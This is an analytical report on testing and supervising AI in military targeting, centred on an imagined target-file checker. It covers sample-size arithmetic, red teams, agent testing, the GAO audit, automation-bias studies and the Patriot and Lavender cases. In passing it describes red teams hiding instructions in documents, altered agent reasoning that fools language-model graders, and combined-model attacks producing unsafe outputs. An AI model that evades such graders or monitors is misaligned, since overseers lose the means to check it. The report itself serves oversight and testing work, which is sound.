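Sources can also agree because they copied the same original. Suppose a database entry has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a second, independent source with the same error rate supports it, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If the second source copied the entry, the chance is still 10 percent, although the entry now appears to be confirmed.

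Software that combines many feeds could make this mistake more common. Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as quoted in The Straits Times, AI is expected to compare data "from multiple platforms to corroborate veracity". This helps if the platforms observed the site separately, but not if they all display copies of the same old entry. The checker should trace each record to its origin and count all copies as one source. If it can't find the origin, it should not treat the record as confirmation.

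### A bad report and a good one

Suppose that on 10 June the checker receives a file on a warehouse that the staff say holds ammunition. The table shows two reports the checker might produce.

| Part | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Current | Outdated |
| Claim it checked | "Valid military site" | The building is an ammunition warehouse |
| Evidence for the claim | Target database, planning map and intelligence summary, all with the date 10 June | One image from 3 March; the database, map and summary all rely on it |
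| Evidence against it | None | An image from 6 June shows a red crescent on the roof and a new ramp; a local news item from 22 May reports that a clinic has opened at this address |
| Assumptions | None | The news item refers to this building; the address matches, but the item gives no coordinates |
| Confidence | 98 percent | Moderate: the new image is clear, but only one report mentions a clinic |
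| Systems it did not search | None listed | The analysts' notes, which the checker cannot open |
| Next step | The file goes to the validation board | The software holds the file for a reviewer |

The bad report is shorter, and a busy reviewer might prefer it. Its sources exist and describe the building as an ammunition warehouse, so a program that only verified citations would pass it. But 10 June is the day the software exported the three records, which all come from the same image. The 98 percent is the model's own estimate, and "valid" is a judgement for the board.

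If the checker had found neither the June image nor the news item, nothing would have contradicted the file. But the file's newest evidence would still have been 99 days old, over the 30-day limit, so the correct answer would have been "unable to tell".

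## Test the system in its role before fielding

Before fielding the target-file checker, a headquarters needs to know how often the checker marks an outdated file "current", which is its most dangerous error. Good sources and clear dates aren't enough for a reviewer to judge how often the checker is wrong.

It should start by deciding how many misses it can accept. With 8 outdated files a day, a 5 percent miss rate would let through about 12 a month, or one every two and a half days. A 1 percent rate would let one through every 12 or 13 days. A 5 percent rate might be tolerable if the validation board looks at the images itself, but even 1 percent is hard to defend if the board relies on the checker. The director of operations should write the standard down before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rate the checker achieved.

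### How many files the test needs

Suppose testers give the checker 59 files known to be outdated, and it misses none. If its true miss rate were 5 percent, its chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8 percent. A checker that bad would seldom pass, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

A checker with miss rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of checking *n* outdated files without a miss. Testers need the smallest *n* that brings this chance below 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the target miss rate gives a good estimate of 60 files for a 5 percent rate and 300 for 1 percent. The exact answers are 59 and 299.

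"95 percent confidence" describes how rarely the test passes a bad checker, not the chance that a particular checker is good. If 20 suppliers each offered a checker that missed 5 percent of outdated files, about one would pass by luck.

| Standard | Outdated files needed if the checker misses none | Outdated files needed if it misses one | Ordinary files that contain enough outdated ones on average, if it misses none | Days to collect them at 200 a day |
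|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5 percent | 59 | 93 | 1,475 | About 7 |
| Miss rate below 1 percent | 299 | 473 | 7,475 | About 37 |

The numbers in the fourth column are large because only 4 percent of files are outdated. About half of all samples of 1,475 files would contain fewer than 59 outdated ones, so testers should plan for a larger sample. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every file without using the checker. At 20 minutes each, 1,475 files would take about 490 hours and 7,475 would take about 2,500, which is more than a year's work for one analyst. Deliberately collecting outdated files from past cases takes much less work, though those files may differ from the ones the checker will process in service.

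The testers must choose the number of permitted misses in advance. If they plan for 59 files, see one miss and then add 34 more to reach 93, a checker with a 5 percent miss rate would get a second chance to pass, raising its overall chance from 4.8 to about 7.5 percent. They also shouldn't let the supplier fix the checker and retest it on the same files, since the fix may work only on those files.

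A strict test also rejects some good systems. A checker that misses only 1 percent of outdated files would have a 45 percent chance of missing at least one of 59 and failing. A supplier that wants to pass reliably has to build a checker considerably better than the standard requires. A headquarters with a little more time can use a larger test that allows a few misses.

#### Sound files matter too

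The test also needs sound files to show how many the checker holds unnecessarily, since a program that held every file would catch every outdated one. Suppose the checker wrongly holds 19 of 300 sound files, or about 6 percent. The true rate is then probably between 4 and 10 percent, which means 8 to 19 needless holds among the day's 192 sound files. With the 8 outdated files added, reviewers would have 16 to 27 files to clear. At 10 minutes each, that would take between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours 30 minutes. The headquarters can use that range to decide how many reviewers it needs.

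"Unable to tell" should count as a hold. It is a safe answer for an outdated file, but a checker that gave it for most sound files would be useless.

### What the sums assume

The calculation treats the files as independent trials. Suppose the 59 files cover only six military bases, and all the files on each base use the same satellite image. The checker's results on all of a base's files would then depend on whether it can read that one image. The test would be closer to six trials than to 59, and six successes are consistent with a miss rate as high as 39 percent. The files should come from many places, dates and sensors.

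The sums are also valid only if the test files resemble the real ones. This is harder to arrange, because testers can only use outdated files that somebody has noticed, and those are likely to be the obvious ones. Suppose 6 of the day's 8 outdated files are obvious and 2 are subtle, and the checker catches every obvious one but only half of the subtle ones. It would miss nothing in a test made up of obvious files, but would miss one outdated file in eight in service. The database error behind the Minab school strike went uncorrected for years, so a collection of errors that staff had found and corrected would not have included it. Testers can reduce the problem by having analysts thoroughly examine a random sample of ordinary files, which is slow but finds errors nobody had noticed.

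An enemy can make both assumptions false. A random sample estimates how often the checker fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. If the enemy learns that a painted tarpaulin makes a new clinic look like the old warehouse, it can put the same tarpaulin on 50 roofs. The checker might miss all 50, however well it did on 299 files, and the failures would not be independent because they would share one cause.

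More random files would not solve this, so the headquarters needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy and searches for ways to fool the system. It might disguise buildings, plant false news items or hide instructions in documents. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search only shows that this team didn't find one in the time it had. The test report should therefore present the red team's results beside the miss rate, without averaging the two.

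### Why a general-purpose assistant needs more tests

If staff use an assistant for 50 tasks, showing that it meets the 5 percent standard on each takes 59 error-free trials per task, or 2,950 in total. Testers can't spread 59 trials across all the tasks instead, because they could miss a task the assistant always fails. An assistant that always failed at one task and never at the other 49 would have an overall error rate of 2 percent if staff used it equally for all 50, and a 30 percent chance of completing 59 random trials without an error.

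Even with 2,950 trials, some tasks could pass by luck. If the assistant failed 5 percent of the time at every task, two or three of the 50 tasks would probably still pass. To be 95 percent confident that no such task passed, the testers would need 135 trials per task, or 6,750 in all.

Few headquarters would test all 50 tasks in the earlier example, and most don't need to. Only six of them could affect whom or what the force attacks. Testing those six takes 354 trials at the 5 percent standard or 1,794 at the 1 percent standard.

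### Testing agents

The checker gives one answer about one file. An agent might search several databases, use results it stored the day before and pass part of the work to another agent, so testers have to judge the whole series of steps.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied whether existing test methods can cope with this. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026. They worked out what each method assumes about the system under test, found eight such assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table draw on the headquarters they imagined.

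| What ordinary tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one case from each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both count as "reassignments", but the second leaves the force exposed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | An ally joins the operation and connects its own agent, with different rules of engagement |
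| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | A small difference in an early step changes the later ones, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Test results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and observers can't tell whether it has new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent |
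| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Supply, strike and reconnaissance agents each produce a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can assess them, and approval becomes routine |

Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into a claim about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. They see the argument as the weak part, because an agent may have passed every required test under conditions that no longer match those in the field. Its paperwork can then be complete even though its behaviour in service remains uncertain.

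They inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents themselves. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the public documents describe. Still, some of the problems follow almost directly from what an agent is. For example, an agent can be connected to a new database after testing, and the test can't have covered it.

#### Narrower claims

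The main advice is to replace broad claims, such as "the agent is safe for planning", with narrower ones that tests can support. For example, a team might claim that an agent works in one advisory role under stated conditions. Carmakers do something similar when they list the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed an automated car, though war is harder to describe in advance than a road network.

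Testers should examine the system's steps as well as its final answer. Suppose an agent doing the checker's job looks at the building next door but still reports "current", which happens to be correct. A test of final answers would pass it, and the same mistake could be fatal with the next file. Permissions and approval gates also help testers by giving them definite rules to try to break.

Testers measure how much an agent's answers vary by running it repeatedly on the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. Running the agent ten times on each of 59 files produces 590 results and shows how often the answer changes. However, testers still have a sample of only 59 files for estimating how the agent will handle new ones.

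Reading hundreds of long records takes time, so some testers have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues consider this useful for exploring and sorting the records but not for certification. In studies they cite, grades changed when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

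When several models or agents work together, the red team should attack the complete system, because certifying each model separately would not be enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each model produced them less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how a well-designed headquarters system would behave.

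They do not assess how to test human supervision, which requires experiments with people. This is a large gap because many armed forces rely on a supervising officer to catch what the tests missed.

### What the GAO found at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has had principles for AI since 2020. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 pieces of work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the auditor published on 14 October 2026, the Pentagon's digital and AI office provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

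Most of the ten projects in the GAO's survey had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This is partly encouraging, because a team has to look for risks before it can test for them. The other four teams may have had a harmless system or an early prototype, or they may not have looked seriously for risks.

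Four officials said that their project's requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Either way, testers may never examine a quality that the requirements leave out, because they normally check a system against its requirements. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, so the four projects did not necessarily break any rules.

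The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after fielding may still have worked on projects that had a monitoring plan. But if the people building a system don't know of a plan, they are unlikely to build in the records that monitoring needs.

Ten cases can't establish how common these problems are across 378 uses. The GAO didn't choose the cases at random, and even if it had, three out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

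The evidence on staffing is firmer because it is a simple count. In February, the Responsible AI Division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts. That is one person for every 126 uses of AI, although the division advises on most of them and does not test each one. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

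Test results from two services aren't comparable if one counts every wrong answer as a miss and the other counts only wrong answers that reached a commander. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions differing interpretations of the guidance as one kind of problem that the council where the services discuss responsible AI could resolve. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

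The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular system in particular conditions. The table shows which changes to the checker should lead to a new test.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
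| A new version of the language model | It makes different mistakes, even if it makes fewer overall | Everything, including sound files and the red team's best attacks |
| A new source of images or records | The images are less clear, or a date field shows when someone exported the record | Files that depend on the new source |
| New users | They misunderstand "current" or skip the list of unsearched systems | An exercise with those users; the software's own miss rate may be unchanged |
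| A new theatre | Buildings, languages, weather and enemy disguises differ | A new set of at least 59 or 299 outdated files from that theatre |

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models makes this testing difficult. Collecting 7,475 ordinary files would take the headquarters 37 days, so a newer model could be due before testing of the last one had begun. A stored collection of files with known answers avoids this delay, because the software can run through it in hours. The headquarters must prevent suppliers from seeing the collection and add new cases regularly.

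For small changes, Richard and colleagues point to medical devices, where the US regulator approves a limited range of modifications in advance. The headquarters might let the supplier correct place names without a new test but require one for any change to how the checker compares images.

#### Reusing an approval

A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems similarly allows an existing approval to carry over when the system, its configuration and its use are all the same. If one base has already tested a jammer, making another base repeat every test would waste time while drones fly overhead.

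The hard part is deciding what counts as the same use. The same jammer, with the same settings, might work safely at a desert outpost but disrupt a hospital's radios or an airport's navigation signals when used at a base near a city. The base could accept the outpost's results on how well the jammer stops drones and test only its effect on the surroundings.

The rule is much harder to apply to agents. Two copies of an agent may start with the same configuration and behave differently a month later because their memories hold different data. "The same configuration" would have to cover memory, tools and connected agents as well as the version number.

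#### When nobody announces a change

People may also change how they use a system even when the software stays the same. Reviewers who once opened every file may start to open only the held ones. Someone may begin running the checker on mobile targets because it is convenient. Whoever has the authority to approve a wider role should hear of such uses before they become routine.

The files can change as well. If the front line moves quickly and the share of outdated files rises from 4 to 10 percent, the checker will receive 20 outdated files a day instead of 8. With the same 5 percent miss rate, it will miss an average of one a day instead of two every five days.

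Random checks would take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose the checker misses 5 percent of outdated files, so that an average of 0.4 of the 180 files it passes each day are outdated. An officer who thoroughly rechecked 10 of the 180 each day would find an outdated file about once every 45 days.

Planting files with known answers is faster. If the headquarters adds two outdated files to the checker's work each day, it will have 60 trials after 30 days, enough to repeat the 59-file test every month. Ordinary code must remove the planted files before they reach the validation board, and the headquarters should test that code first.

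For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it the same inputs as the one in service. If their outputs begin to differ, the cause may be something the agent in service has accumulated in memory. They also warn that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, so part of the comparison should stay fixed. Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a new approval, so a headquarters will have to choose a threshold and revise it with experience.

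### Letting operators and combat decide

This testing takes time, and some people in the Pentagon think operators' judgment and use in combat are better tests. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for a separate command for autonomous warfare, reflects this view. According to KJZZ, Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

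There are good reasons to field a system before it is fully tested. A test range can't reproduce everything an enemy will do, and a jamming method may be obsolete by the time testers have copied it. Operators find faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a warning that is unreadable in sunlight. If a base has no working defence against drones, an imperfect one may also save lives during the months that a full test would take.

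Another argument is that operators' trust in a system, shown by their willingness to use it, is evidence that it works. Operators are likely to rely on a system that has worked for them and may ignore one that has failed them, even if it has an impressive certificate.

However, people can trust a system more than the evidence justifies. A reviewer who sees the checker catch 20 outdated files in a row will probably be impressed, but a checker that misses 5 percent of outdated files would still catch 20 in a row more than a third of the time. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told Military Times that operators need to learn a system's limits through testing and training so that they don't automatically defer to it. He also said that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", which suggests that good tests would serve the operators' interests too.

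How much a unit learns about a system in combat depends on whether anyone finds out about its mistakes. If a counter-drone gun misses, the crew see the drone keep coming. After a week they will know a lot about the gun, and they will quickly learn whether it overheats and how the enemy adapts. But if the checker fails to flag an outdated file, the strike may look successful on the screen, and the staff may not learn for months who was in the building.

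Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes with a new system and learns of no mistaken ones. If it always learned of its mistakes, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 3 percent. If it learned of only one mistake in four, the true rate could be almost 12 percent. Combat records also lack a comparison, since nobody knows how the staff would have handled the same targets without AI.

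A headquarters can get much of the benefit of field use without the danger by running the checker in the background. For about 37 days, the checker would process every real file but would not hold any, and reviewers would not see its answers, so a wrong answer would not reach anyone who could act on it. Analysts would separately establish which files were outdated, and the headquarters would compare their findings with the checker's answers. The files would be recent, and some would contain whatever tricks the enemy was using that month.

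Testing a system without letting it act doesn't suit a counter-drone gun, because crews learn little about its aim if it never fires. The force can instead start using the gun where a mistake would do the least harm, such as a remote outpost with no civilian aircraft nearby, and let crews there report faults directly to the engineers. Their experience would be good evidence for using the gun at other remote outposts, but it would still need separate tests for a base beside an airport.

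## Give the human reviewer time and information to decide

Tests of the checker measure how often the software is wrong. In use, an officer reads its report before a file moves on, so the number of errors that reach the validation board also depends on that officer. The Pentagon relies heavily on this human step. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Secretary Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions". Lyngaas adds that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

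An approval is a real decision if the reviewer would have refused a bad file. To do that, the reviewer needs enough time to examine the file, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and permission to refuse. A headquarters can test whether reviewers are making real decisions by planting outdated files that the checker has marked "current" and counting how many they refuse. If they approve all of them, their approval adds nothing to the checker's.

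### How much time there is

Suppose two reviewers each work ten hours a day, or 1,200 minutes in total. With 200 files a day, they have 6 minutes per file. If faster software raises the number to 1,000 files, they have 72 seconds per file.

Even 72 seconds is optimistic, because flagged files take longer. Suppose the checker catches 90 percent of outdated files in service, where some are harder to catch than those in the tests, and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound files. On average, it will flag 7.2 of the day's 8 outdated files and 9.6 of the 192 sound ones. That makes about 17 flags a day, 43 percent of them correct. The table assumes that each flag takes 10 minutes to clear and that 4 percent of files are outdated at either pace.

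| | 200 files a day | 1,000 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | About 17 | 84 |
| Time spent on flags | 2 hours 48 minutes | 14 hours |
| Time left for each unflagged file | 5 minutes 38 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Outdated files the checker misses | 0.8 | 4 |

False alarms matter because people get used to them. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept stopping with obscure error messages. Operators pressed "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one repeatedly overdosed a patient by restarting the machine during a real malfunction. With 43 percent of flags right, reviewers have good reason to take each one seriously. If the checker wrongly flagged 20 percent of the files that were sound, reviewers would get about 46 flags a day, and only 16 percent would be right.

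The 0.8 bad files a day that the checker misses are harder to find, because it also passes about 182 sound ones. Roughly one file in 229 is bad. A reviewer who independently finds 70 percent of the missed files leaves 0.24 a day, or about one every four days. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated database as the checker may find none of them, however long the review takes. If that database causes half of the misses and the reviewer finds 70 percent of the rest, 0.52 a day will get through.

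The 70 percent is an assumption, but the actual rate can be measured with planted files. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted files, their true catch rate is probably between 56 and 81 percent. As in the checker's own tests, the planted files must not be too obvious.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which the instructions described as either thoroughly tested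 or still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people becoming overconfident about what AI can do when they know a little about it.

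However, those rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to follow advice more than bias. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little to lose by following a machine's advice. The results for people who did badly in practice are better evidence that experience helps. Among them, those with more AI background were better at telling when to take the AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

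#### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group. The paper's raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the advice was right.

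This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. The difference in the groups' results remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so training is a plausible explanation. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the claim is true.

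The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high, though it would be alarming if true, because the checker's warnings are useless if reviewers dismiss them. The study counts 229 rejections by cadets in 516 rounds. Only about half of those 516 rounds should have had correct advice, so cadets would have ignored almost nine in ten correct recommendations on an easy task. More likely, the count includes cadets who kept a right answer that the AI had agreed with.

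Neither experiment covers the checker's most dangerous error, which is passing an outdated file. The reviewer then gets no warning to accept or reject, and so may fail to act. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission and say their design could not test for it. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. A better checker could therefore make its reviewers less careful.

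#### When people cannot check for themselves

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on AI in two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer.

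When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, although it had told them it could make mistakes. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. Making the robot look less human hardly helped. A version that gave its advice in a plain text box still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

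Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't soldiers and that the task was nothing like real targeting. It was a memory test in which nobody could go back to the evidence. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they seldom followed wrong advice. The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but Holbrook's participants were also more likely to defer to the machine when they had been unsure of their first answer. People seem to rely on a machine most when they have no other way to find the answer.

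AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that wrong AI predictions tend to make even experts perform worse.

#### Officers and exam papers

Most evidence on serving officers concerns their attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose and remained under some human control. The survey could not measure how often they would miss an error, but it does suggest that a safeguard could fail if a commander trusts the checker because a reviewer is watching it, the reviewer trusts it because it passed its tests, and nobody examines the file.

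In *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce of the Army's Command and General Staff College proposes that the military test AI, and officers practise with it, in the less dangerous "grade chain", the marking of student essays, before relying on it in the kill chain. His college built an AI grading assistant called Athena and had it mark 50 exams that teachers had already graded. Athena's score was within five percentage points of the teacher's on 84 percent of the exams, and the average difference was 2.6 points.

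This measures how often Athena and the teachers agree when they work separately. It doesn't show whether a teacher who sees Athena's grade first would notice a bad one. The college could test that by giving teachers 50 exams with wrong grades attached to 10 of them.

Joyce's team also had Athena imitate 50 graders, some strict and some lenient, and then added 50 more using a second language model. When the simulated graders disagree, the reviewer has a good reason to look again. Their agreement is less informative because all 100 run on just two models, which makes them closer to two opinions than to 100.

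### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon described its Patriot air-defence system as automated with a human override, meaning crews could stop it. But according to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shot down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

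Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when one of them hit the Tornado. The Army then introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot still shot down the F-18.

Analysts disagree about the main cause. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, blamed training. According to Breaking Defense, he wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the software. It traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the code, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that a force's doctrine, training and certification can themselves create automation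 bias.

These explanations are compatible. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in Patriot's tracking and friend-or-foe identification, combined with an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The software made the mistake, and that practice made the crews unlikely to question it. Fixing a checker that misreads dates is likewise a separate task from training reviewers to notice its next fault.

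### Lavender

Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza is the best-known case in which people may have approved targets too quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published a report based on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants and the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its information systems as tools that help analysts.

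Kahn and colleagues also write, in a footnote citing a Washington Post article, that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They present no evidence of their own on how long the reviews took.

If the officers' account is right, the review was almost worthless. One person could check 1,000 names in five and a half hours. About 100 of those names would be wrong, and checking that each target was male would not catch a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter.

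If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much uncertainty to accept. A lower threshold puts more wrong names on the list, and even a careful reviewer can remove only those that other evidence contradicts. Both accounts could be true, since a headquarters could set a low threshold and also hurry its reviewers. Outsiders cannot tell whether one or both happened without records of the threshold, the time spent on review and the names rejected.

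### The case against human override

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a military AI system. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Any van they see might carry explosives or a family, so they must judge from its movements, the timing and how unusual its behaviour is. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can build them into a model, which will apply them without fatigue or fear. If the situation is too new for the model, a stressed person with seconds to decide will probably do no better.

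He adds that every system must balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Commanders and lawyers should settle that balance beforehand, because operators under fire would each settle it differently. People would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but they would not second-guess individual decisions.

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board, seems to support him. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down. However, Ding includes the *Vincennes* among the accidents in which software development choices were central, so it is not a clear example of people overruling a reliable system.

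Letting reviewers override the checker could also make the results worse. A reviewer who finds 70 percent of the outdated files the checker misses stops 0.56 a day. But reviewers can also dismiss correct flags, of which there are 7.2 a day. If they wrongly dismissed 20 percent of those, 1.44 outdated files would go back into the process each day, and 1.68 in total would reach the board, compared with 0.8 without human review. Review reduces the number of outdated files reaching the board only if reviewers wrongly dismiss fewer than about 8 percent of correct flags.

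Without the reviewers, the 9.6 sound files that the checker wrongly flags each day would remain on hold. Some might concern an enemy position that is firing on friendly troops.

Santoro's argument depends on the operator having no more information than the system. That is often true of an air-defence crew facing a missile. In a headquarters with 5 minutes per file, a reviewer can telephone the analyst who wrote the report or open a database that the checker can't search. People can also ask for another image when a case is unfamiliar, although a well-designed system can do that too.

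He is more persuasive about setting the balance early. The checker's 30-day limit for images of buildings is one such decision, and reviewers should not each invent their own limit. He also makes a good case for watching for wider failures as well as reading single files. If the checker's flags fell from 17 a day to 5, every file might look normal even though the pattern showed that something had broken.

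### Designing the review

#### Judge first

The reviewer should record an answer before seeing the checker's report. The software can show the file and its images, ask the reviewer to enter the date of the newest evidence and say whether it supports the claim, and then reveal the report. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the AI offers advice, or having it offer advice only on request. The experiment they cite in support involved planning healthy meals, so a headquarters should test the idea on target files.

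Having reviewers judge first isn't enough by itself. Holbrook's participants did so and still changed their answers most of the time when the AI disagreed. A reviewer who changes an answer should therefore have to name the image or record that justifies the change. If neither the reviewer's answer nor the checker's is supported by one, a second officer should look at the file without seeing either answer.

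#### Show the evidence against

The screen should show the strongest evidence against the checker's answer beside the evidence for it, including when the answer is "current". Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs prompt people to verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Two dated photographs may therefore help the reviewer more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning from a language model.

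The reviewer also needs at least one source that the checker didn't use. Otherwise, even a careful review can only show whether the checker copied the database correctly.

#### Cap the number of files

If an unflagged file takes 5 minutes to review and a flagged one takes 10, the average is about 5.4 minutes, and two reviewers can handle about 220 files a day. To review 1,000 files in a day, as many as the targets US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign, the headquarters would need about nine reviewers. These figures don't include breaks, so the real cap should be lower.

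Commanders will often want more than the cap allows. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". A commander who needs 1,000 files by morning can bring in more reviewers, postpone the least urgent targets, or leave most of the unflagged files unread. The last option may be defensible for warships at sea, but the board should then know which files no person has read.

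#### Train and certify the reviewers

For the checker's reviewers, the examination that CSET recommends should include outdated files that the checker passed, files it flagged correctly and files it flagged by mistake, because a reviewer can do well on one kind of case and badly on another.

Reviewers should take the exam at their normal working pace. An officer who finds 70 percent of planted files with 6 minutes for each might find far fewer with 24 seconds for each, and only the second result would apply on a day with 1,000 files. Reviewers should also get their results, ideally the same day. Holbrook's participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was random.

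## Keep records and assign responsibility

Even well-trained reviewers will sometimes let an outdated file through, and the headquarters may find out only after a strike. Investigators then have to establish what the checker reported, what each officer saw and why the strike went ahead. They can do this only if the software saved that information at the time.

### The decision record

The table shows a record for an imaginary file that the checker passed.

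| What to record | Example | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Checker version 4.2, with the exact version of its language model | Run the same software again |
| Task | "Is the evidence in file 117, version 3, current?" | Establish whether the request was within the role |
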